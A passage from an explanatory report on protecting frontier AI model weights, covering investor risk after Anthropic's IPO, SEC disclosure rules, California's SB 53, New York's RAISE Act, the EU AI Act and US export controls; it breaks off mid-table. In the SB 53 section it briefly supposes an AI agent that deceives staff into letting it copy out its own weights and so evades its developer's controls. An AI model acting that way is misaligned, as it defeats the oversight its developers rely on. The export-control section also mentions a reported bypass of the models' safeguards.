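The sceptic is also right about older models. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little from the closed one, and the developer has less reason to make researchers put up with strict controls on it. But the closed model's weights may reveal training methods that the developer still uses, and the model may have an ability that the open one lacks and that public benchmarks missed.

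Models need protection against tampering for as long as people use them. If a saboteur alters a model that writes software for a bank, an equally good model published by a rival developer doesn't help the bank.

The argument against weight security is weakest for the newest models, especially unreleased ones. A developer could keep its strictest rules for these and relax the rules on copying older models as open-weight models catch up. It would first need to test for itself whether the open models had caught up, including on the dangerous abilities that its own filters hide from the public.

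## Why do investors treat model security as a financial risk?

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company raised $81 billion in what WPXI calls the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Investors paid mainly for profits they expect in later years. Those profits depend on Anthropic continuing to have models its competitors lack, and a theft of weights could suddenly end that advantage for any one model.

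### What a lead is worth

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, or a profit of about $1.85 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's finances on the blog thezvi. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 135 years to earn the roughly $1 trillion the market expected it to be worth, so that valuation only makes sense if profits grow enormously.

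Anthropic may not be able to stay ahead for long enough. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company in first place in June but warned that the lead could be fleeting, especially as Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Analysts at the financial data company PitchBook estimated that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, so between a quarter and half of it would be left after a year. The analysts expected customers to leave more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, because many have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software, and replacing it takes work.

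Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Much of what investors are paying for is therefore models and research methods that customers never see.

### How a theft would reach the accounts

A competitor with a stolen copy of a model could sell a similar service without having paid to develop it, so the original developer would have to lower its prices or lose customers. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, warns investors in its amended share prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026), that competitors and "bad actors" may try to replicate its AI. It adds that stronger competition could mean lower prices, fewer customers and a smaller market share.

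Lost sales would hurt profits quickly because a developer can't cut its costs to match. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* says that most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with third-quarter sales running at about $67 billion a year.

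The following example shows how the damage depends on the length of the lead. The developer sells $5.6 billion a month, which was Anthropic's average in the third quarter, but all the other numbers are assumed. Suppose that when a competitor starts selling a stolen copy, the developer has to cut its prices by 20 per cent and still loses 15 per cent of its usage. Its revenue falls to

0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68

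of what it was, a loss of 32 per cent, or about $1.8 billion a month. If its costs stay the same, an 11 per cent margin, worth about $0.6 billion a month, turns into a monthly loss of $1.2 billion. Suppose also that the competitor would have matched the model by itself six months after its release. The theft then costs the developer:

| Competitor starts selling the copy | Months of lead lost | Revenue lost |
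|---|---|---|
| On the day of release | 6 | $10.8 billion |
| Three months later | 3 | $5.4 billion |
| Five months later | 1 | $1.8 billion |
| Six months later | 0 | None |

Even the largest of these losses is only about 1 per cent of the value of a $1 trillion company. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive several such thefts. Its share price might still fall by much more than 1 per cent, because investors would ask whether the next model was any safer. A thief who also took research methods could shorten Anthropic's lead with every later model.

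The example assumes that the thief wants to sell the model. If an intelligence service ran a stolen copy in secret, the developer might not lose any customers.

A theft could also cost money in ways that have nothing to do with a competing product:

- **Government restrictions.** In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, asked whether the company's valuation reflected the government's willingness to switch off its main product overnight. That dispute was about safeguards, but a government could react in the same way to a theft.
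- **Delays.** A developer that discovers an intrusion may have to stop training or hold back a release until it knows how the thief got in. Anthropic's training delay in November shows that it will sometimes accept this cost even without an incident.
- **Liability.** If criminals used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer for guarding it carelessly. The developer would reply that the criminals were responsible. No court has decided such a case, and defending one would be expensive even for a developer that won.
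- **Nervous customers.** Anthropic depends on a small number of customers and sales channels for much of its revenue, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Losing one large customer who no longer trusted its security would show up in the accounts.

A model theft at another company could also hurt Anthropic. Anthropic warns investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation.

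### What the companies tell their investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a prospectus on Form S-1 that describes its business and the main risks to it. Anthropic's prospectus, from October 2026, has 335 pages, and 93 of them are about risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that hackers could reach confidential information about its finances, models and other intellectual property, along with users' personal data. It names states, state-sponsored groups and insiders with legitimate access as possible attackers. Someone might apply for a job under a false identity to steal information, or an outsider might pressure an employee to hand it over. These are close to the "human intelligence" routes on RAND's list, which a company can't block by improving its software.

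Investors should not read too much into the length of the list. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before an IPO. One reason is that shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned them about. Investors also can't judge from a warning that states might steal information how likely theft is, or how much better protected one developer is than another.

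Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives a similar warning in its annual report for 2025. It mentions data theft by states, wrongdoing by insiders and the possible loss of trade secrets, and says that attacks can be hard to detect for long periods. The passage doesn't mention model weights. SpaceX is more specific about AI, but the copying techniques it names, distillation and model extraction, don't involve stealing the weights file.

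Alphabet can be vaguer than Anthropic about model security because it earns most of its money from advertising, and Anthropic has no comparable business. The theft of a Gemini model would seriously embarrass Alphabet, but people would still use Google's search engine the next day.

### Why insurance covers little of this

A company can usually pass on part of a risk by buying insurance, but Anthropic tells investors that it may not be able to buy enough. According to CBS News, it warns that covering a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate."

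Insurance works best when losses are many, small and separate. A firm that insures 100,000 houses can predict fairly well how many will burn down in a year and charge each owner accordingly. There are only a few frontier developers, and there is no well-documented case of an intruder stealing weights from one of them, so an insurer has almost nothing to base a price on.

The possible size of the loss is a bigger obstacle. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a stolen model causes $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, and a developer with revenue of $67 billion could pay a premium of that size. But the insurer would need $100 billion in the year the theft happened. It might also face claims from many other customers at once if criminals used the stolen model to attack them.

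Companies without insurance lose a source of pressure to improve their security, as well as a source of money to cover losses. Insurers often require their customers to take precautions, such as using hardware security keys, and charge more to those who don't. An insurer covering $100 billion of damage would have a strong reason to send its own inspectors.

### What must a listed company disclose?

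The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, adopted rules in 2023 that require a listed company to report a cyber incident in a public filing, Form 8-K, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

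A company normally has four business days to report an incident to investors, counted from when it decides the incident is material, not from the theft or its discovery. The SEC requires companies to make that decision "without unreasonable delay", but a company can't assess a theft it hasn't noticed. Google took about nineteen months to notice Linwei Ding's first uploads. If a theft of model weights went unnoticed for as long, the model would be obsolete by the time investors learned of the theft.

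The US Attorney General can also postpone a report that would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. The delay can last 30 days at first and up to 120 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the SEC can grant more time after that. The government might seek a delay if a foreign state stole a frontier model, for example while it investigated which other companies the same spies had breached.

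Listed companies must also describe in their annual Form 10-K how they manage cyber risks, including how they identify these risks, whether they use outside assessors, how they oversee suppliers, and who is responsible on the board and in management. Anthropic's first such report, for 2026, is due in early 2027. The rules don't require a developer to disclose its RAND security level or the number of people who can copy its weights, so two companies with very different protection could publish similar descriptions.

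Anthropic had none of these duties before it listed. If Bloomberg had not reported the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic could have kept it from investors. A developer that stays private can still keep such incidents from investors, subject to any other laws that apply.

### When would a theft of weights be material?

Under a test the US Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The SEC has explained that when judging materiality, a company should look beyond immediate financial losses, because harm to its reputation, customer relationships or ability to compete can be enough.

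The theft of Anthropic's best model would almost certainly be material by that test. In the worked example, it could cost up to $10.8 billion in revenue, and the company would also have to explain why its next model was safe. The theft of an old model would probably not be material if anyone could download an equally good one for free, unless the theft exposed training methods still in use. An internal model is harder to judge because it brings in no sales, but if it helps to build all its successors, losing it could matter more to shareholders than losing a product.

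The same theft could be material to a smaller company but not to a larger one. Microsoft reported in January 2024 that Russian state hackers had accessed some of its senior leaders' email accounts, but said the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. Even a serious intrusion by a state can have little financial effect on a company that large. If a spy stole equally capable models from Anthropic and Alphabet, the danger to everyone else would be the same, but Anthropic would probably have to tell the public, while Alphabet would have a better argument for keeping quiet.

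Several small losses can also add up. The SEC's definition of an incident includes a series of related events, and Alphabet warns shareholders that individually immaterial problems may be material together. A thief who sends out a model's weights in thousands of small pieces has committed one theft, even if each transfer looked minor.

Some of the most valuable losses might fall outside the reporting rule, since it covers unauthorised events on or through a company's information systems. The rule would probably cover an employee who copies weights to a drive. But an engineer who explains a remembered training method to a new employer, or a spy who records a meeting, may not have used any system improperly.

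A company that knows of a theft risks a penalty if it still describes theft as only a possibility. In 2024 the SEC fined the IT company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had broken in and taken data. The warnings are therefore slightly more informative than they look, but only about thefts that a company has discovered.

### Do markets react to model security?

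Three recent market movements may reflect investor concern about model security, but none followed a theft, and each has other plausible causes.

Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on November 30, the day it announced its training delay. The shares had been up 8 per cent earlier in the day, according to a Financial Times report cited by HuffPost Greece (2026). The price would probably have fallen if investors had thought only about delayed products, so they may have decided that better security was worth a six-week delay. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and prices often swing widely after an IPO. Amodei also proposed new laws that day, which some investors might have expected to hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. WPXI gives no cause for the rise, and one day's price isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

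Bitcoin's fall in early December had a clearer connection with AI. Bitcoin owners rely on cryptography to stop others from spending their coins. On December 2, the National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive US systems to replace older cryptography faster because of recent mathematical discoveries. Bitcoin fell from above $59,000 that afternoon to $48,260 two days later, according to ETV Bharat's *Why A Cybersecurity Scare Sent Bitcoin And Other Cryptocurrencies Down Sharply?* (2026). The Israeli news site ynet's *נחתך בחצי תוך חודש* (2026) reports that it later fell to $40,906, then recovered to about $44,500 after OpenAI and Anthropic tried to calm fears.

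Bitcoin had already lost about 22 per cent in November, though, when investors withdrew $6.2 billion from US bitcoin funds. ynet attributes the withdrawals to persistent inflation and an expected rise in interest rates. A Coinbase strategist quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Meteorický pád z kryptoměnového nebe* (2026) called it the steepest monthly fall since June 2022. Some sellers may also have misunderstood the news. On December 1 Anthropic had published four papers about lattice cryptography, a newer kind of cryptography. Crypto Valley Journal's *NSA guidance deepens concern over quantum risk for Bitcoin* (2026) points out that bitcoin doesn't use it. The agency's warning didn't name bitcoin, and nobody has confirmed whether the agency had those papers in mind.

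The timing still suggests that the cryptography news made the fall worse. Investors were frightened because AI had found the weaknesses, and they would have had the same reason to sell even if both companies' models had been perfectly guarded.

Cybersecurity shares have both risen and fallen on this kind of news. On March 27, 2026, after Anthropic had accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 draft files, some of them about Mythos, shares in CrowdStrike fell 5.4 per cent, Palo Alto Networks 5.5 per cent and Tenable 8.3 per cent (ShareCompare, 2026). Investors were reacting to what the files described rather than to Anthropic's security failure. Digital Today attributes the falls to concern that AI companies' own tools would take customers from security firms.

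Investors had the same concern in February, when Anthropic introduced a tool that scans code for flaws and some of the same shares fell by even more. CrowdStrike lost nearly 10 per cent and Tenable 12 per cent in one day, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). The wider market also fell by about 1 per cent on March 27, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026). That decline accounts for a small part of the drop in cybersecurity shares that day.

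Analysts doubted at the time that the reaction made sense. The bank Berenberg thought the reported abilities were not new in principle. Another bank, Stephens, argued that a model like Mythos might increase cyber threats instead of reducing the need for security, as Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* reports. Investors seem to have adopted that view by December 3, when CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each gained about 14 per cent, according to allAfrica's *Bitcoin Slides Toward $50,000 As Encryption Fears Drive Investors* (2026).

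These movements show that investors respond strongly to what new models can do. No listed developer has reported losing its weights, so it is unknown whether investors would sell shares in one that did.

### Is pressure from investors enough?

Investors want a developer to spend money on security as long as the spending saves the company more than it costs. The public would want it to count everyone's losses. Suppose a security programme costs $500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $10.8 billion, the programme saves it

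0.02 × $10.8 billion = $216 million

a year on average, and a company that cared only about profit would turn it down. Now suppose the stolen model would also do $50 billion of damage to other people. The programme saves them a further $1 billion a year, so for society as a whole it is worth more than twice its cost. The figures are again assumed, but the gap appears whenever much of the harm falls on people who don't own the company.

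Cryptocurrencies lost about $300 billion in value over two days in the week of the cryptography news, according to allAfrica, which gives some idea of how large losses to outsiders can be. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to compensate anyone, and it would be odd to blame them for weaknesses that had always existed. But if someone had stolen one of their models and used it to empty people's accounts, most of the losses would have fallen on the same kind of outsiders.

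The gap between financial loss and danger is probably widest when a state steals a model, since a state that keeps its copy secret doesn't reduce the developer's sales. In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei argued that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services. A stolen model used in the same way would be just as dangerous, and the theft might never appear in anyone's accounts.

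Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, however great the damage. On disclosure, The State of AI points out that securities law assumes the worst outcome for investors is financial. A prospectus can warn shareholders about a catastrophe, but it does nothing for people who would be harmed by one and own no shares.

A pension fund that owns shares in Anthropic probably also owns shares in banks, hospitals and software companies, so it would bear part of the damage from a stolen model and might want more security than Anthropic's profits alone would justify. It would have trouble insisting, though, because Anthropic's founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Their majority also protects them from shareholders who want less security and faster releases. Security therefore depends heavily on the founders' judgement. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s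 new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raised the concern in the spring that Mythos had concentrated a great deal of risk in one barely regulated company while giving thieves more reason to target it.

Investors will probably pay for defences against criminals and competitors, since those defences protect the company's sales. They have much less reason to pay for SL5, which would slow research and is meant to stop the attackers most likely to keep a theft secret.

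## What do laws and regulators require?

Investors have little reason to pay for defences against states, so those defences depend on developers' own judgement and on governments. As of December 2026, three laws deal directly with the security of frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Only the EU law requires a level of security, which it describes simply as "adequate". The state laws require large developers to publish a description of their security and follow it. The US federal government has no general rule on how developers must guard their weights, although it put export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026.

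| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Security duty | Publish a description and follow it | Publish a detailed description and follow it | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately |
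| When a developer must report stolen weights | If the theft causes death or bodily injury | The same | If it is a serious breach, under the code of practice |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days, under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's clause on unreleased weights

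SB 53 puts its main duties on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it handles ten subjects. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives the full list. The seventh subject is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

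The law doesn't define "unreleased". The word probably covers all weights that a developer has not published, including those of a closed-weight model on sale, because its customers never receive the weights. A narrower reading would protect a model only until its launch, and lawmakers had no obvious reason to want that.

A developer can satisfy the clause with weak security if it describes that security honestly. The law sets no minimum and doesn't mention RAND's levels. But a developer violates the law if it breaks its published framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

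This gives developers a reason to make vague promises. If a developer writes that two people approve every transfer of weights, a single unapproved transfer breaks the law. If it writes that it restricts access "as appropriate", a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation. The argument over whether a cloud provider's staff counted as insiders under Anthropic's policy shows how long people can disagree about one phrase. A developer can also weaken its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

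Outsiders have few ways to find out whether a company follows its framework. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers may also redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

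That leaves employees as an important source of information. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious risks. Developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. An engineer outside this group who notices unlogged copies of a model has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

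The fine is small for the companies it is meant to influence. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A prosecutor might count many violations, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fines alone would not persuade anyone to build an SL4 data centre.

### Why most thefts would go unreported

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to model weights, tampering with them and exfiltrating them count as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury.

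Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model and runs it in secret. Nobody is hurt at first, so this part of the definition doesn't apply, even if the developer discovers the theft the same day. If the service later uses the model in an attack that injures people, the developer may never learn of the connection. The developer might still disclose the theft under securities rules if it is publicly listed and judges the loss material.

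The law is stricter about models that deceive their developers. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls outside a test, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is hurt. So if nobody was hurt, a developer might have to report an AI agent that tricked staff into letting it copy out its own weights, but not a human spy who used the same trick.

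Large developers must also send California a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. This makes California one of the few governments with a legal right to information about models that the public cannot use.

Most of these requirements don't apply to smaller developers. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million doesn't need a framework. It must still report critical safety incidents, but the law's penalty clause applies only to large developers. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, so it probably has little revenue, but a model it trained could still be worth stealing.

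### New York's version

New York began with a much tougher law and then replaced most of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The original required a yearly independent audit, banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, protected whistleblowers, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The amendments removed these provisions, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

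The reporting duty narrowed too. An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill made the theft or escape of a frontier model's weights reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same definition of a reportable incident as California's law.

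New York's amended act also copies California's clause on unreleased weights, but words it slightly differently. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A regulator could use New York's wording to reject a framework that only promises appropriate measures.

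New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's. The 72 hours start when a developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't delay its report by putting off the decision.

New York may also be stricter in practice because its regulator can make rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already oversees cybersecurity at banks and insurers, can consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could, for example, try to require more information after an incident. Large developers must register with the office every two years, name their main owners and pay a share of its costs.

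### The EU's duty to protect

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", wherever they are based, if they put the model on the European market. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The earlier example of a training run, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the EU threshold but reach only 12 per cent of the one in those states.

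A provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, though it is hard to decide what "adequate" means. Unlike the American duty, this requirement makes poor security illegal even if the company has described it accurately.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show the European Commission some other adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories first set a "security goal" stating which attackers their defences should stop. The goal must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do.

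The code lists measures to meet that goal. A signatory keeps a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and uses confidential computing where feasible. The signatory also limits how many people can access the weights without going through a hardened interface, checks the backgrounds of staff with access, and brings in outside reviewers. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

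The code requires every security goal to cover roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3. If the reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic are right, both companies are close to the minimum the code requires. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so it may not fully meet the requirement to cover insider threats. The code is less definite about state attackers, because each company decides which attackers it expects beyond the required ones.

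Under the code, signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, even if no one is hurt. The code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one.

Fines under the AI Act can be large enough to outweigh the money a company would save by neglecting security. For a company with a yearly turnover of $67 billion, which was Anthropic's annualised rate in the third quarter, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be about $2 billion. If the company could save $500 million by skipping a security programme, the expected fine would exceed the saving if the company thought it had more than a 25 per cent chance of having to pay.

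It is less clear how the Act treats a model that a company never sells. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but under the code, signatories should protect their models throughout their life, including before release. A model that stays inside an American company and never becomes part of a product might fall outside both the Act and the code.

### A voluntary federal scheme

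President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners.

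The order rules out using this section to require a licence to develop or release models. It also deals mainly with what a model could do to other people's computers. It covers model weights only indirectly, by requiring suitable cybersecurity and insider-risk protection when developers share a model with the government.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the NSA defines covered models narrowly. It adds that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models. This is a practical worry because RAND's list of severe breaches includes US intelligence agencies.

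Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum that deals more directly with theft. In it, he tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI technology. The help could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support, but developers don't have to accept it or meet any particular standard.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, including foreign employees at its American offices. Officials were reacting to a reported method of bypassing the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and that other companies' models had similar ones. Because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, it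 switched both models off for everyone.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often uses such letters to stop American companies from selling chip equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

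Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two powers the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations allow the department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

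Mayer Brown found weaknesses in both. The risk that foreign spies would use the models had some factual basis, but a rule about particular countries' military intelligence services is an odd basis for restricting a Canadian programmer. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power.

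The procedure was also disputed. In a June 18 letter, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice steps in the 2018 act. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

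On June 26 the department allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both models. According to the letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), this included the requirement for a "deemed export", which means giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI avoided a similar order, but that the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

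Export controls do little to prevent theft, because spies will ignore the licensing rules. They can reduce the number of insiders by keeping foreign staff away from a model. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, says that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, which the institute sees as a danger. But nationality is a crude way to identify spies. Ana Montes, for example, spied for Cuba and was a US citizen. And a developer that lost half its researchers this way would lose many of the people who build its defences.

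### The earlier rule on exporting weights

The United States once had a rule that covered model weights themselves. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned exports of AI chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of certain closed-weight models, defined by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A developer would have needed to consider the rule before copying such a model to a data centre abroad. The rule did not cover open-weight models, according to its abstract in the Federal Register.

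The licence requirement never took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

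The Commerce Department formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this included the export category for weights. Five months earlier, the department had treated access to two models as an export, and the deleted category was the only one written for the weights of such models.

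The new rule may still make stolen weights less useful to a Chinese company, which would need chips to run them. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China. This makes it harder for those companies to rent advanced chips abroad.

### The undisclosed-models loophole

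Both federal actions in June did not cover the models that would be most valuable to a thief. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole" and defines undisclosed models as those that only a company's own staff know about and can use. It estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

The executive order offers the government up to 30 days with a model before its planned release to trusted partners. If the developer plans no such release, there is no date from which to count the 30 days. Developers can also ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as covered, but the order doesn't specify whether that leads to testing. The export controls named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. Anthropic's foreign staff could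 have used that successor while the older models were off limits.

If a foreign state stole such a model, it might have better hacking tools than the US government, which would not know that those tools existed. The institute proposes three ways to prevent this:

| Proposal | What the government would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the voluntary scheme to undisclosed models | Access as soon as a model equals or beats the company's best | Companies can decline |
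| Make access compulsory | The same, from every top company | More people and systems with access to the model |
| Require regular reports, perhaps monthly | Test scores, computing use and known weaknesses | Officials can't check the results for themselves |

Under all three, a company would have to disclose any model that matches or exceeds the company's previous best on the government's classified hacking tests, whatever the model's stage of development. This is harder to evade than a rule based on release dates, because a company can't avoid it by saying it never intended to sell that version. But a company may beat its own record every few days during a training run, so the rule would also need to set a minimum improvement. It would also miss a model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking, until the government developed tests for biology too.

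Regular reports look like the best place to start. The government would learn from them which models need protection, and a report is much less useful to a spy than access to the model, especially since it wouldn't have to reveal how the company trained the model. The institute overlooks that California already receives summaries about internal use, but their quarterly schedule is slow. Anthropic's Model 3 and Model 4 finished training within about two months of each other, so a state official could be reading about one model when its successor was already in use.

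None of these proposals would require companies to improve their security. A government that learned a company was keeping a dangerous model on a poorly protected server would still need the power to make the company move it.

### Proposals for federal legislation

Congress could create that power, but it could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Cooley notes that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without replacing them, the California and New York clauses on unreleased weights, which are the main American legal duties on the subject, could disappear.

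Anthropic has its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. It would override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to show for a security problem, because an official might be able to prove that a data centre was vulnerable to Chinese spies but not that a catastrophe was about to happen.

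Amodei's November essay goes further, proposing that the government be able to block risky training, that evaluators work inside the companies, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Control over training is more useful for weight security than control over release, because a thief can steal a model as soon as it exists. The waiting period would also give a company time to move a new model to a better protected cluster before hundreds of staff and AI agents began using it.

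The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing of frontier models. An evaluation just before deployment comes late for protecting a model's weights, because staff may already have been using the model for months.

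### Who should enforce a security standard?

RAND's 262 controls for SL3 give lawmakers something specific to require, but somebody would have to check that companies follow them. Another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such regimes work less well when the body in charge, the requirements, the checks or the penalties are weak. California's law has an authority and a penalty, but it lets each company write its own security requirements and provides for no inspections.

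The study describes four ways to organise enforcement and rates them on the security achieved, the likely compliance and the burden on industry. The table adds an estimate of how soon each could start, based on what would have to be set up first.

| Approach | Cost to developers | Speed | How outsiders could verify security |
|---|---|---|---|
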